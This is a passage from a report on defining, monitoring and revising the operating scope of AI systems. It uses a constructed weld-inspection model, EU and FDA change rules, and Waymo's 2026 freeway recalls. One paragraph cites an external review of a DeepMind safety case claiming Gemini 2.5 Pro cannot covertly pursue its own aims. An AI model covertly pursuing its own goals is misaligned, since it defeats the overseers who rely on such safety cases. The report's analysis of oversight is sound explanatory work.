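The records must also let someone reconstruct what happened. For each weld, B should keep the photograph, the score, the flag, the operator's action, the light reading, the batch of steel and the software versions. Without the batch number, an engineer might see that misses rose in June but could not easily connect the rise with the supplier.

### What researchers have yet to solve

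The National Academies list ten research gaps, several of which affect monitoring. They found little academic work, and few standards or engineering practices, on evaluating learned components once they are part of a larger system or in operation. Researchers still mostly test a model by itself, under conditions like those it was trained in. They less often test how a model copes with moderate changes, and very rarely test how a whole system recovers from an unexpected one. The report calls for evaluation methods that cover all of this throughout a system's life.

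It also calls for metrics tied to particular variables, situations and tasks, since general performance measures are usually not enough to assess safety. Another gap is the lack of public test data for safety-critical uses that is divided into scenarios and records how severe the possible harm is in each. With such data, a developer could compare monitors by the harm they prevent as well as by the number of odd inputs they recognise.

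The National Academies leave open some more basic questions, including whether engineers can bound how far conditions will shift after deployment and whether they can estimate how many kinds of object are missing from the training data. They also ask whether training on huge collections of unrelated images would make unfamiliar objects easier to detect. Such training might help with oil, since the images would include many shiny surfaces, but a network can represent shine well and still not indicate that the shine is hiding a crack.

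## Which findings should reopen the scope, and what are the options?

A finding is a reason to rescope when it contradicts a claim in the written scope, such as that the model works on the steel factory B buys or that operators act on its alarms. Rescoping means revising the domain, purpose, user interaction or performance requirements and repeating the checks that depend on them. A model with 90% sensitivity is expected to miss about ten defective welds a day at factory B, so one returned weld is weak evidence that anything has changed.

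### A procedure for rescoping

The steps below combine practice from automated driving, medical devices and EU product law, because no single standard sets out the whole procedure.

1. Contain the risk by sending the affected cases to a person or ceasing to rely on the output.
2. Confirm the finding with fresh data.
3. Ask which of the four scoping decisions it contradicts.
4. Choose a response.
5. Repeat every check that the finding or the response affects.

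Containment comes first because confirming a finding takes time, and B makes 10,000 welds a day. Engineers of automated vehicles plan containment before release. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) treats exits from the ODD as inevitable for a vehicle in an open environment. To argue that such an exit is safe, engineers must show that the vehicle classifies the conditions correctly, recognises that it has left the domain, and then carries out a "minimal risk maneuver", such as stopping in a safe place. If the vehicle often fails to recognise heavy snowfall, it will keep driving in it instead of starting the manoeuvre.

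A factory also has to find and isolate the defective parts it has already shipped. If sensitivity fell to 50% ten days ago, the model has since passed about 500 defective welds, and the factory needs the batch numbers to trace them.

The third step often takes some thought, because the same symptom can have different causes.

| Finding at factory B (constructed) | Decision it contradicts | What no longer holds |
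|---|---|---|
| Oil on the steel hides cracks | Operational design domain | The March sensitivity, for oiled welds |
| Operators dismiss 30% of true alarms | User interaction | Any detection rate that assumed they act on all of them |
| A manager ranks welders by flag rate | Intended purpose | The claim that anyone has tested the system for its actual use |
| A weld breaks and injures someone, although the model met its 90% requirement | Performance requirements | The argument that 90% is enough |

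One finding can contradict two decisions. If operators dismiss alarms because they can't see the crack under the oil, both the domain and the user interaction need revision.

There are six main responses, and each requires its own checks.

| Response | Example at factory B (constructed) | Checks to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Repair within the scope | Wipe off the oil before the camera takes the photograph | Whether wiped welds give the same results as dry ones |
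| Narrower domain | Send oiled batches to an inspector | Whether job sheets identify those batches; the inspector's workload |
| Wider domain with new evidence | Retrain the model on oiled welds | Sensitivity and specificity on oiled and dry welds |
| Changed user interaction | Make confirming an alarm as easy as dismissing it | How often operators act on true alarms |
| Changed purpose | Have an inspector examine every weld, with the flags as a guide | Detection by model and inspector together; legal classification |
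| Withdrawal | Switch the model off | Whether people can do the job without it |

Narrowing the domain is often the quickest response because it requires no new evidence about the model. Waymo did this when it cut back its robotaxis' freeway driving. But someone still has to handle the excluded cases, such as the patients in the Thai clinics whose photographs were rejected. Withdrawing the system would cause a similar problem at B, because the line operators there have never learned to inspect welds.

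### How many missed defects should trigger a review?

Suppose B's inspectors examine 300 randomly chosen unflagged welds every day. In normal operation, about 10 of the day's 8,920 unflagged welds are defective, so the expected number in the sample is

300 × 10 / 8,920 = 0.34

If the count varies as independent rare events do (a Poisson distribution), the chance of finding three or more is

1 − e^(−0.34) × (1 + 0.34 + 0.34²/2) ≈ 0.5%

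Three missed defects in one audit are therefore grounds for a review. They don't prove that something has changed, because each audit has a 0.5% chance of producing this result even if nothing has. Over 250 daily audits, B should expect 1.2 false triggers, and the chance of at least one is about 71%.

The owner can reduce this number by raising the limit, but real problems then last longer. The table compares three limits. The last two columns assume that sensitivity suddenly falls from 90% to 50%, so the model misses 40 more defective welds a day.

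| Defects that trigger a review | False triggers in 250 audits | Average wait after the fall | Extra missed defects by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 11 | 2 days | 80 |
| 3 or more | 1.2 | 4 days | 170 |
| 4 or more | 0.1 | 11 days | 450 |

The ten-day limit from the monitoring plan, more than 8 defects in 3,000 welds, produces fewer errors of both kinds than the daily limit over the same ten days, but nobody acts until the ten days are over. B could use both limits, the daily one for sudden failures and the ten-day one for smaller changes, if it accepts a few more false triggers.

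#### Confirming the trigger

The inspectors should confirm a trigger on welds they have not yet examined. They should not count the three defects that caused it again, because the team would not be checking further if the first sample had been good. A second sample of 300 would be too small, since inspectors would find three or more defects in it less than a quarter of the time even if sensitivity had fallen to 50%. With 1,500 fresh welds and a limit of five defects, the factory would confirm such a fall more than 90% of the time and a false trigger no more than 3% of the time.

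A confirmed rise in missed defects has two possible explanations. The model misses 30 defective welds a day if its sensitivity has fallen to 70%, but also if its sensitivity is still 90% and the welders now make 300 defective welds a day instead of 100. The number of flags helps distinguish the two cases, because it would be about 1,060 a day in the first, close to the usual 1,080, and about 1,240 in the second. In the second case, the model's sensitivity hasn't changed and the factory should look at its welding, although it may also decide that 90% is no longer enough.

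#### Who should set the limit

The errors in the table harm different people. A false trigger stops production and hurts the production manager's figures, while late detection harms whoever relies on the weld. A production manager who sets the limit alone therefore has a reason to choose four. If the manager sets it after the first bad audit, there is a reason to choose any number higher than the audit found. It seems better for the factory to agree on the limit with its customer beforehand, and to let someone whose pay doesn't depend on output decide when to stop.

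Engineers make a related demand of safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given context. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examined Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own aims. The reviewers wanted the case to explain "what observed behavior would result in it becoming invalid", because the developer was actively trying to improve some of the abilities that the argument relied on the model lacking. Factory B has a milder version of this problem if its sales team is seeking aluminium orders while its safety argument assumes steel.

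### When a new source of perturbation appears

Suppose the review at B finds that the oil is the cause. That would be a reason to doubt the domain and the test data, but not the operators, who never see the welds the model passes.

The engineers should first check the wording of the domain. If it says "dry, bare steel", B has moved outside it, and the March test results still hold for the conditions they describe. If it says only "bare steel", most readers would think it includes steel with a thin film of oil. The domain was then broader than the tests supported, and the same wording may be misleading every other factory that uses the system. In that case B should tell the vendor, and the vendor should tell factory A, even if nobody at A has noticed a problem.

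The best response depends on numbers the factory can estimate. Suppose only 30% of B's steel is oiled, and the model finds half of the defects on oiled steel and 90% on the rest. Overall sensitivity is then 78%, so the model misses 22 defective welds a day instead of 10.

B could send the 3,000 oiled welds a day to an inspector who also sees the model's flags. If the inspector accepts every true alarm and finds 80% of the defects the model missed, detection on oiled steel is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8, or 90%, and overall detection returns to its old level. That might be acceptable for a week but too expensive for a year. Wiping the sheets could cost less, and most of the old evidence would still apply because the camera would again photograph dry steel. Someone would have to test whether wiping leaves streaks.

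Retraining the model would widen the domain but require the most evidence. To show at least 90% sensitivity on oiled steel with 95% confidence, the new model would have to catch every defect in a test of 29 defective oiled welds, about one day's production, or pass a longer test that allows some misses. The factory would also need separate welds for training, and it would have to retest dry steel in case retraining had made the model less reliable there.

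### When operators develop a new bias

At B, a second inspector re-examines 300 randomly chosen dismissed welds each month, and finding more than four defects triggers an investigation. If operators act on 95% of true alarms, the sample should contain about 1.4 defects, and the count will exceed four by chance about once in six or seven years. If operators start dismissing 30% of true alarms, the sample should contain about eight defects, and the count will exceed four in nine months out of ten.

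This finding invalidates the claims that assumed correct use, most importantly that B stops 90% of its defective welds, when it now stops 63%. The model's test results still hold, so photographing more welds would add nothing.

To confirm the bias, the factory would need to find out why operators dismiss the alarms. It could show the dismissed photographs to experienced inspectors on the same screen. If the inspectors can't see the cracks either, the display is inadequate and more training won't help. If they can, the cause may be the signature that operators need to confirm an alarm, or the eleven false alarms they see for every true one.

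Too many false alarms can justify making the model less sensitive. Suppose a higher alarm threshold lowers sensitivity from 90% to 80% but raises specificity from 90% to 97%. The operators then see 297 false alarms a day instead of 990. If the shorter list leads them to act on 95% of true alarms, B stops 76% of its defective welds, up from 63%, even though its model misses twice as many. The owner has to measure whether the operators do respond this well, and measure sensitivity and specificity again at the new threshold.

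If B has adopted the 98% requirement, none of this is enough. A change of purpose might be enough, because an alert inspector who looked at every weld, as at factory A, could bring combined detection to 98%. On oiled steel, where the model finds only half of the defects, the same arrangement would reach 90%. An owner who can't have every weld inspected would then have to withdraw the system or build something else.

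### Working out which evidence survives

Repeating every test after every change would be safe but expensive, and a team that expects the expense may avoid reporting the change. Change impact analysis identifies which evidence a change affects. *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (2014) explains that old evidence can fail because it describes an earlier version of the design or reflects outdated assumptions about how or where people use the system. It proposes software that highlights some of these effects automatically.

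*Cross-Domain Safety Analysis to Support ODD Expansion for Autonomous Systems* (2025), from the German software engineering institute Fraunhofer IESE, describes three situations that call for "ODD change management", where ODD stands for operational design domain. A company may start with a small domain and expand it, take a system approved for Japan to Europe, or move a warehouse vehicle onto public roads. The last is the hardest because the laws and standards change as well as the conditions.

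The method begins with a model of the environment that links each element to the safety requirements and analyses that depend on it. Engineers compare two domains using shared abstract concepts. Warehouse workers and pedestrians, for example, could both come under "Humans at Risk", so an engineer can see which requirements about workers need a counterpart on the road. When an element changes, an algorithm follows the links and lists the requirements that need attention. *Concept and Metamodel to Support Cross-Domain Safety Analysis for ODD Expansion* (Reich, Hillen and colleagues, 2023) presents the underlying concept.

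At factory B, the same reasoning would produce a list like this one.

| Evidence (constructed) | Depends on | After the oil | After the new operator bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's sensitivity and specificity in March | Dry steel, camera, model | Falls for oiled welds | Survives |
| The claim that 99.9% of unflagged welds are good | Sensitivity, specificity, defect rate | Falls | Survives |
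| Combined detection by model and operators | Sensitivity, screen, operators' behaviour | Falls | Falls |
| The test that the light sensor detects glare | Sensor, windows | Survives | Survives |
| The definition of a defect | The customer's contract | Survives | Survives |

The response needs an analysis of its own. If B retrains the model, the first row falls for dry steel too.

The algorithm can follow only recorded links. If nobody wrote down that the March test used dry steel, the analysis will report that oil affects nothing. Links can also be too coarse. If every test depends on "the weld", every change invalidates everything. Fraunhofer IESE says there is no guidance on how much detail an ODD needs, so choosing the right level is largely a matter of experience.

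Fraunhofer IESE has tried the approach on an example system from Bosch, which it converted into a digital model that traces how a change to one part affects the others. It presents the results as services for sale and gives no figures for the work saved or the effects missed. *Comprehensive Change Impact Analysis Applied to Advanced Automotive Systems* (2024) has the same aim for cars, whose makers usually modify a vehicle they have already assured to be safe.

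The links also need protection from unreviewed edits. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (2025) argues that an ODD should be controlled like other safety documents, with a validation review and an impact analysis for every update. Without that control, someone at B could delete "dry" from the domain to remove an awkward finding.

### When EU law treats a change as substantial

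The EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change to a system already on the market or in service that the provider did not foresee or plan for in the original assessment. The change must also either affect compliance with the high-risk requirements or modify the intended purpose that was assessed.

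The definition of a substantial modification concerns changes to the system. The steel supplier's oil doesn't change the system, so it is hard to see how it could qualify, however many defects the model now misses. The same applies when operators slowly fall into bad habits. But a company's response to these problems can qualify, such as retraining the model. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) also includes new arrangements for human oversight among the changes that may alter a system's risks. (CERRE is a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, and its series on the Act had support or input from both.) A company could therefore avoid a new assessment by leaving a known problem alone. Article 26 limits this temptation by requiring deployers to suspend use of a high-risk system if they have reason to think it presents a risk even when they follow the instructions.

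A new assessment can reuse some earlier test results. CERRE points to the Blue Guide, the European Commission's handbook on product rules, under which a company does not have to repeat tests on aspects that a modification does not affect. A factory can use a good impact analysis to show which aspects those are, but without one it may have to repeat everything.

#### Changes planned in advance

Under Article 43(4), a change to a system that continues to learn in use is not a substantial modification if the provider determined the change in advance, documented it and had it covered by the first conformity assessment. CERRE adds that the system's performance must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment.

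This makes the first assessment very important. CERRE discusses a hypothetical system for screening job applicants. In one version, its owner retrains it on the latest twelve months of applications, which slightly shifts its accuracy between demographic groups. In another, the personnel department uses the vendor's own settings to change the scoring weights and lower the shortlist cut-off, without touching the code or the training data. Whether either change is substantial depends partly on what the vendor anticipated. A vendor that describes a broad range of changes at the start has more to test then and less later. CERRE calls this a strategic choice that also determines how much work falls on customers.

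CERRE uses a hospital example to show a weakness of assessing each system separately. One system estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to set its threshold for raising an alarm on the ward. The first system's provider recalibrates its model on newer patients, as its plan allows, and improves its accuracy for elderly people. The ward system, which relied on the old scores, may now perform worse even though nobody has changed it. Neither system has necessarily undergone a substantial modification. For the ward system, the update is a new perturbation source, and its domain should have specified which version of the risk score it can use.

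#### What guidance exists in 2026

The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 don't settle these questions because they cover only classification, with guidance on compliance duties to follow (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*). In June, CERRE was still urging the Commission to include criteria, a typology of changes and lists of examples in its forthcoming guidelines on substantial modification. It suggested borrowing from draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, which assesses software updates by whether they create new risks or change the likelihood or impact of known ones. The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, defines substantial modification similarly.

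### Changes the FDA authorises in advance

The FDA has developed advance approval further. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its device and, if the FDA authorises both, make the planned changes without a new application for each. The latest version of the guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), was reissued on 18 August 2025 and keeps the three-part structure of the final guidance from December 2024.

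Suppose a company sells software that screens retinal photographs and expects clinics to buy a new camera. The first part of its plan, the description of modifications, would state that the software will accept images from that camera and how well it must perform on them. The modification protocol would describe how the company will collect data, retrain and test the model, and inform users, with acceptance criteria fixed in advance. In the impact assessment, the company would weigh the benefits and risks, such as retraining making the software worse on photographs from the old camera, and explain how the tests would reveal this.

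The FDA recommends that a plan cover a limited number of specific modifications that the manufacturer can verify and validate. A plan to "improve the model as needed" would not be specific enough. The modifications must keep the device within its intended use and should generally keep it within its indications for use. Suitable changes include retraining on the same type of data, accepting a new source of the same input, and adapting the device to a particular group of patients within the original population.

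The plan can also cover automatic updates and updates that differ between sites. The FDA suggests clear boundaries on what the software may change automatically, and it wants the manufacturer to describe which site conditions justify a different version. Local adaptation is useful. With the second Epic sepsis model, for example, each hospital needed its own alert threshold.

If a retrained model misses its acceptance criterion, the manufacturer can't lower the criterion and release the model. The FDA would treat that as a deviation from the plan, which generally makes the device "adulterated and misbranded", so selling it across state lines is illegal. Changing the plan itself usually requires a new submission. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the 2025 version of the guidance also explains when a modification still needs its own application.

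These limits make the plan better suited to expected changes than to surprises. The manufacturer in the example could prepare for a new camera because it knew one was coming, but it could not have planned specifically for a source of glare that nobody had imagined. The FDA's three types of modification also don't directly address users who begin to ignore correct alarms. A manufacturer that discovers either problem may have to submit a new application.

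Few manufacturers use the plans so far. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, studied AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of the 794 devices (5.4%) had a plan, as Eglovitch (2026) reported in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. Of those plans, 72% reported all three parts and a way to notify users. Dabek and colleagues call the low use a possible missed opportunity but could not identify the cause. Some manufacturers may not intend to change their devices. Use may rise, since the final guidance on AI devices came out only in December 2024. In *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, the FDA put final guidance on such plans for medical devices in general on its priority list.

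### Should a system be able to extend its own domain?

In all these procedures, a person decides in advance or afterwards what the new domain should be. In *From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution Leveraging the Operational Design Domain*, Weyns and Andersson (2023) argue that people will eventually be unable to keep up, because computing systems are becoming more complex, run around the clock and face changing demands. They therefore want systems that can extend their own domains while in operation.

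They define an ODD as a set of working points, each of which pairs a context with a level of usefulness that the system can provide there. Extending the domain means adding a new set of points:

domain after the change = original domain ∪ extension

When the system detects conditions outside its domain, it goes to a safe state. It then searches a catalogue of software components, whose data sheets list the conditions each can handle, and tests candidates in a sandbox, a simulated environment where mistakes do no harm. If a candidate can handle the new conditions, the system installs it. Human experts may guide the process through a dashboard.

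The example is a network of wireless sensors that can deliver at most 30 packets a second. Its owners want up to 40, even under interference that would have slowed the old network below 30. The system finds a radio module whose data sheet lists a rate of up to 50, tests it in the sandbox and installs it. Weyns and Andersson have not built this system, and they describe their architecture as exploratory and partly speculative. They also acknowledge that the domain boundaries of many practical systems are unknown, which makes it difficult for a system to detect when it has left its domain.

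The sensor network is a favourable example because it can count the packets that arrive, which soon shows whether the change worked. The weld model has no comparable check. Suppose it detects the oiled welds, labels them with its own predictions, retrains on those labels and tests itself against them. It had classified 50 of every 100 defective oiled welds as good, and the retrained model reproduces those labels. Its sensitivity in the sandbox is therefore 100%, while its true sensitivity is still 50%. A better sandbox would not solve this, because only an inspector or a pressure test can supply the correct labels.

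Whether a system can safely extend its domain therefore depends more on whether its outputs are checked promptly and independently than on how sophisticated its software is. The consequences of an error also matter, since a lost packet can be sent again but a cracked weld may already be in a car when someone finds it.

A more cautious approach is to let a system switch between domains that engineers have already defined and tested. Fraunhofer's *Safety Implications of transitioning through ODDs* considers a car following another on a highway when the weather worsens. Its following distance was safe before but is too short on a slippery road. The car must therefore check whether it could still stop if the vehicle ahead braked hard, and how long it would need to restore a safe distance. Depending on the thresholds set for both checks, it may continue or must carry out a minimum-risk manoeuvre.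 Even a switch between two approved domains can be dangerous for a few seconds, so engineers have to test the transition as well as the domains.

Under a fixed scope with human approval, a system may keep making known errors while the company prepares its evidence. The FDA's plans shorten that delay for foreseen changes. For other changes, it seems reasonable to let software narrow its domain immediately but require a person's approval before widening it again. At B, a surface sensor could send oiled welds to an inspector as soon as it detected the oil. The model would judge those welds again only after engineers had tested it on photographs labelled by an inspector.

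## What happened when Waymo's driving domain was widened to freeways and cut back?

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, added freeways to its public service in November 2025 and has since removed them twice. Manufacturers must explain each safety recall to the regulator NHTSA, so some of Waymo's reasoning is public.

### The first rides and the June recall

Waymo first offered freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix, initially to a select group of riders (ABC11, *Waymo self-driving cars to hit Los Angeles, San Francisco Bay Area*, 2025). Its cars had already driven themselves on freeways for years. It later added Miami and Austin, bringing freeway rides to five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

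The problems started in Phoenix, according to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a form that the manufacturer fills in. On 11 April 2026, one car drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone, and five did the same on 19 April. A Waymo safety committee restricted freeway driving until the company had improved the cars' awareness of closures and their response to them.

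On 18 May, seven cars entered lanes under construction in the Bay Area, this time by driving between cones. Waymo says the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding another hazard on the freeway, or both. In the second case, a car could detect the cones correctly and still treat the gap between them as the safer path. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that a San Francisco couple's robotaxi sped through a construction zone that month with police in pursuit.

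Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and on 8 June its safety board decided to recall all 3,871 driving systems capable of using freeways without a driver. Waymo owns the cars, so it installed the new software itself, between 16 and 29 June. The update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority relative to other hazards, and made a car slow down when it might be in one. Waymo also changed how it identifies planned closures and gave its remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered one.

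The report to NHTSA dates the first return to freeways to 25 June. *Waymo suspends driverless freeway rides nationwide after California ban* (Sataua, 2026) dates the gradual return of rides from late July. Both dates could be right if the first cars carried no paying passengers.

### The return of the problem in autumn

Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November, according to the next recall filing, as reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The eight presumably include three cars that drove into a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. The next day, a Waymo car in San Francisco tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were running a traffic break, in which police slow or hold the traffic behind them. The car briefly used the shoulder before the police blocked that too.

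Waymo updated its software on 6 November so that its cars would encounter closed lanes less often. Three days later, three more cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed.

On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) added a restriction to Waymo's permit that bars driverless operation and driverless testing on the state's freeways. According to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026), a DMV spokesman said the freeway operations "pose an imminent hazard to public safety" because cars kept entering construction zones where people were working. Waymo suspended commercial freeway rides in its other markets the same day, although the order applied only in California. It is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

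Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The recall over closed freeway lanes covers 4,488 vehicles with the fifth or sixth generation of the driving system. It had no final remedy as of 30 November, so the cars are staying off freeways for now. The other recall, which concerns people directing traffic by hand, followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions but something then temporarily blocked the officer from view. Waymo had finished the update for this recall on 6 November.

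### A road whose rules change overnight

The California DMV approved Waymo's expanded ODD for Northern California on 21 November 2025. A map on the website of the CPUC, the state's utilities commission, outlines the area covered but could not show which lanes a road crew would close on a given night in May.

Waymo never intended its cars to drive in closed lanes, so a closure is a boundary of the domain that can appear inside the mapped area at short notice. The car has to recognise the closure and stay out of the closed lanes. This is a stricter requirement than being able to drive on a freeway, and a car that drives very well on freeways can still fail to meet it.

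The traffic break suggests that the weakness extends beyond construction zones. Closed ramps, coned lanes and police vehicles driving slowly across a freeway look very different, but in each case someone has temporarily changed who may use the road. A team that listed only "construction zones" as a condition would miss the traffic break. Listing "temporary traffic control" and each form it can take would give the team a better chance of testing them all.

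The wording matters because the June repair improved the car's response to emergency vehicles only when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone. If the car in San Francisco did not mistake the traffic break for a construction zone, the improvement would not have helped it.

### Why did the repairs not hold?

Waymo's first repair addressed the route cars had used to enter in April. Correct, timely information about planned closures can keep a car away from a closed ramp. It helps much less when a car is already on the freeway and has to interpret a row of cones, which the cars failed to do in May.

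The June update addressed this problem, so the autumn entries are harder to explain. The new filing, as Wilkins quotes it, again describes a system "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. Perhaps the update enabled the software to handle layouts like those of 18 May, but the autumn crews set out their cones differently. Or the update may have worked on most closures but still left too many failures. A tenfold drop in the failure rate would still leave as many entries if the cars passed ten times as many closures. We can't tell which explanation is right from the number of entries alone, because it doesn't include the closures that the cars handled correctly.

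A software recall is complete once every car has the update, but that doesn't show that the update fixes the problem. NHTSA is now asking whether the remedy worked in another Waymo recall, which concerned cars passing stopped school buses with flashing red lights. Claims Journal reports that most of those violations happened after the company said it had deployed the fix.

The entries also came in clusters. The two freeway recalls cover 24 of them, and at least 18 happened on four days, if the autumn total includes the cars on Route 101. Cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same cones. A fleet can so go from no entries to seven in a day, and a month without entries may mean only that no crew set up the kind of closure the software mishandles.

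### Why only the freeways?

Waymo and the DMV responded to the finding by narrowing the domain to exclude freeways. They could have excluded only closed lanes, but the cars would then have needed to recognise closed lanes, which they had failed to do. Because freeways are on the map, the routing software can avoid them with near certainty, even if a car misidentifies a traffic cone.

Excluding the smallest category that the system can identify reliably seems a good general rule for an emergency restriction, even if that category is much larger than the one causing the trouble. The drawback is that Waymo also gave up all the freeway driving that had gone well.

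Waymo had done something similar for floods. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* describes an empty car that came to an impassable flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit on 20 April 2026, and slowed but did not stop. According to a letter from NHTSA, the interim remedy was to tighten the weather limits on operations and update the maps. A forecast of heavy rain covers many roads that won't flood, but the company can act on it before any car has to judge how deep the water is.

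Most of the earlier evidence for city streets still holds after the freeway finding. City streets have construction zones too, but cars move more slowly there, so they have more time to stop and usually do less harm if they don't. Waymo still provides more than half a million rides a week on these streets. The city domain has faults too. The recall over hand signals concerns intersections, and there Waymo repaired the software and kept driving. The decisions to cut back freeway driving and to continue city driving both depend on a judgement about how bad the next failure could be.

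### What the crash figures can and cannot settle

There are serious arguments in Waymo's favor. The company reports that over more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injuries or worse, and 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. Nobody was hurt in the Route 101 closure, and the company reports no collision in any of the 11 autumn entries. It also restricted its own freeway driving in April and May, and in November it went further than California required.

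But an average over all miles can hide a failure in a rare condition, as in the example of the railway detector. Suppose one mile in 100,000 is in or beside a freeway closure, which would be 2,700 of the 270 million. Suppose also that human drivers crash equally often in closures and elsewhere, and that Waymo's cars are 100 times as likely as a human to cause an injury in a closure. If their injury crash rate elsewhere is 18% of the human one, the overall rate relative to humans is

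0.99999 × 0.18 + 0.00001 × 100 ≈ 0.181

Waymo would still report 82% fewer injury crashes, after rounding. The numbers for closures are invented, but any condition this rare could be very dangerous without visibly changing the total.

The absence of injuries is weak evidence for a different reason. If each entry had a 24% chance of ending in a collision, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no collisions in 11 entries. That calculation assumes the entries were independent, but entries into the same closure minutes apart were not. Crash statistics also leave out an entry that ends harmlessly because the crew happened to be working 200 metres further on.

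Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, raised another problem with the average. As Sataua reports, he pointed out that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so the cars that drove many of those miles may differ from the ones on the road today. For example, Waymo installed the construction-zone update from the June recall between 16 and 29 June, and its total runs to the end of that month, so nearly all of the 270 million miles come from before the repair. The total can't show whether the repair worked, though it is still useful evidence about ordinary driving.

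The ban could cause more injuries than it prevents if Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on the freeway outside construction zones. Some people who can't take a robotaxi on the freeway will take a car with a human driver, and humans also drive into construction zones. To weigh this, a regulator would need crash rates for freeways alone and some measure of how often human drivers enter closures. Reimer would require more than parity with human drivers, and told Fortune that if Waymo is going to expand, "it's gotta be magnitudes safer".

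### What Waymo has to show to return

The DMV's restriction stays until Waymo demonstrates "effective corrective actions to address the deficiencies" that led to it. Sataua describes this as showing that the cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards. The DMV's public statement doesn't specify a number of tests or a permitted failure rate.

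The incidents suggest what a useful demonstration would contain.

| Situation | Failure in 2026 | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Closed ramp | Six cars passed the signs in Phoenix | Closures that are missing from the car's map |
| Coned lane | Seven cars drove between cones in the Bay Area | Varied cone layouts, with another hazard that makes the closed lane tempting |
| Traffic break | One car tried to pass the police | Patrol vehicles with no construction nearby |
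| Car already inside a closure | A car sped on through a construction zone | How soon it slows, and how soon remote staff respond |

The last row tests people as well as software, since Waymo made remote help part of its June remedy.

In each test, Waymo should count closures rather than cars, because seven cars that pass the same cones correctly provide little more evidence than one. By the same arithmetic as for the welds, its cars would need to pass 299 separate closures without entering any to show with 95% confidence that they enter fewer than 1% of them. Even 1% might be far too high for a fleet that passes many closures a night.

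Waiting for an accident-free period would take longer. The 11 autumn entries fell on at most seven of the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. Even if it was seven, Waymo would need about 170 days with the same amount of driving and no entry to show that such days had become ten times rarer. Test drivers can work faster because they can look up where crews plan to work and drive there. But they have to let the car continue far enough to show what it would have done, which is uncomfortable near people on foot. A closed course with dummy workers is safer but will contain only the layouts that someone thought of.

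Another approach would rely less on recognition. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes an emergency rule that lets local officials send manufacturers a temporary "do not enter" zone, which cars already inside must leave. Road crews could announce lane closures in the same way. This would help with planned work, as Waymo's own closure information should already do. But crews start late and move cones, and a highway patrol officer may begin a traffic break before anyone can send a message.

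### Snow and new cities

Waymo says it usually expands in steps, including closed-course trials and phased testing on public roads, according to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. It has approached winter weather similarly, sending cars with specialists on board to snowy places such as Michigan's Upper Peninsula to gather data before relying on the cars there.

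Waymo expanded to freeways in a similar way, with years of testing and then a small group of riders. Expanding in steps limits how many people a fault can harm, but a step reveals a fault only if the condition that triggers it occurs during that step. If a fault appears on average once in a million freeway miles, a trial of 500,000 miles has about a 61% chance of missing it. The fault will then appear soon after the service grows, with passengers in the cars.

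Snow is in some ways easier to add to a driving domain than lane closures. A team can find plenty of snow by spending a winter in northern Michigan, and a company can use the forecast to take its cars off the road before a storm. A lane closure affects a few hundred metres of road and may last one night, so a test fleet can drive for months without meeting a difficult one.

Moving to a new city changes driving conditions less uniformly than snow does. The same driving system failed in different ways in Phoenix and the Bay Area within six weeks, so a good record with closures in one city would be incomplete evidence that it can handle them in the next. New conditions can also combine. In Denver, where Waymo already carries passengers on city streets, snow can bury lane markings and the bases of cones, and a car that handles snow and cones separately may still fail when they occur together.

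## Can general-purpose models and agents be scoped in this way?

The weld model and Waymo's driving software each perform one task, so their makers can at least try to list the conditions for it. A language model, by contrast, is a program trained on huge amounts of text to respond to whatever text it receives, so it accepts almost any request, and customers use it for things its maker never listed. Its operational design domain and intended purpose are both still unsettled when the maker finishes training it.

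Suppose factory B gives its line operators an assistant built on such a model. The assistant should answer questions about weld repairs from the factory's manual, look up weld records, and open repair tickets. It is an agent because it can choose and carry out actions as well as write text. An operator could also ask it to translate a letter from the tax office, and a manager could ask which welder had the most flagged welds this month. The model would probably try to do both.

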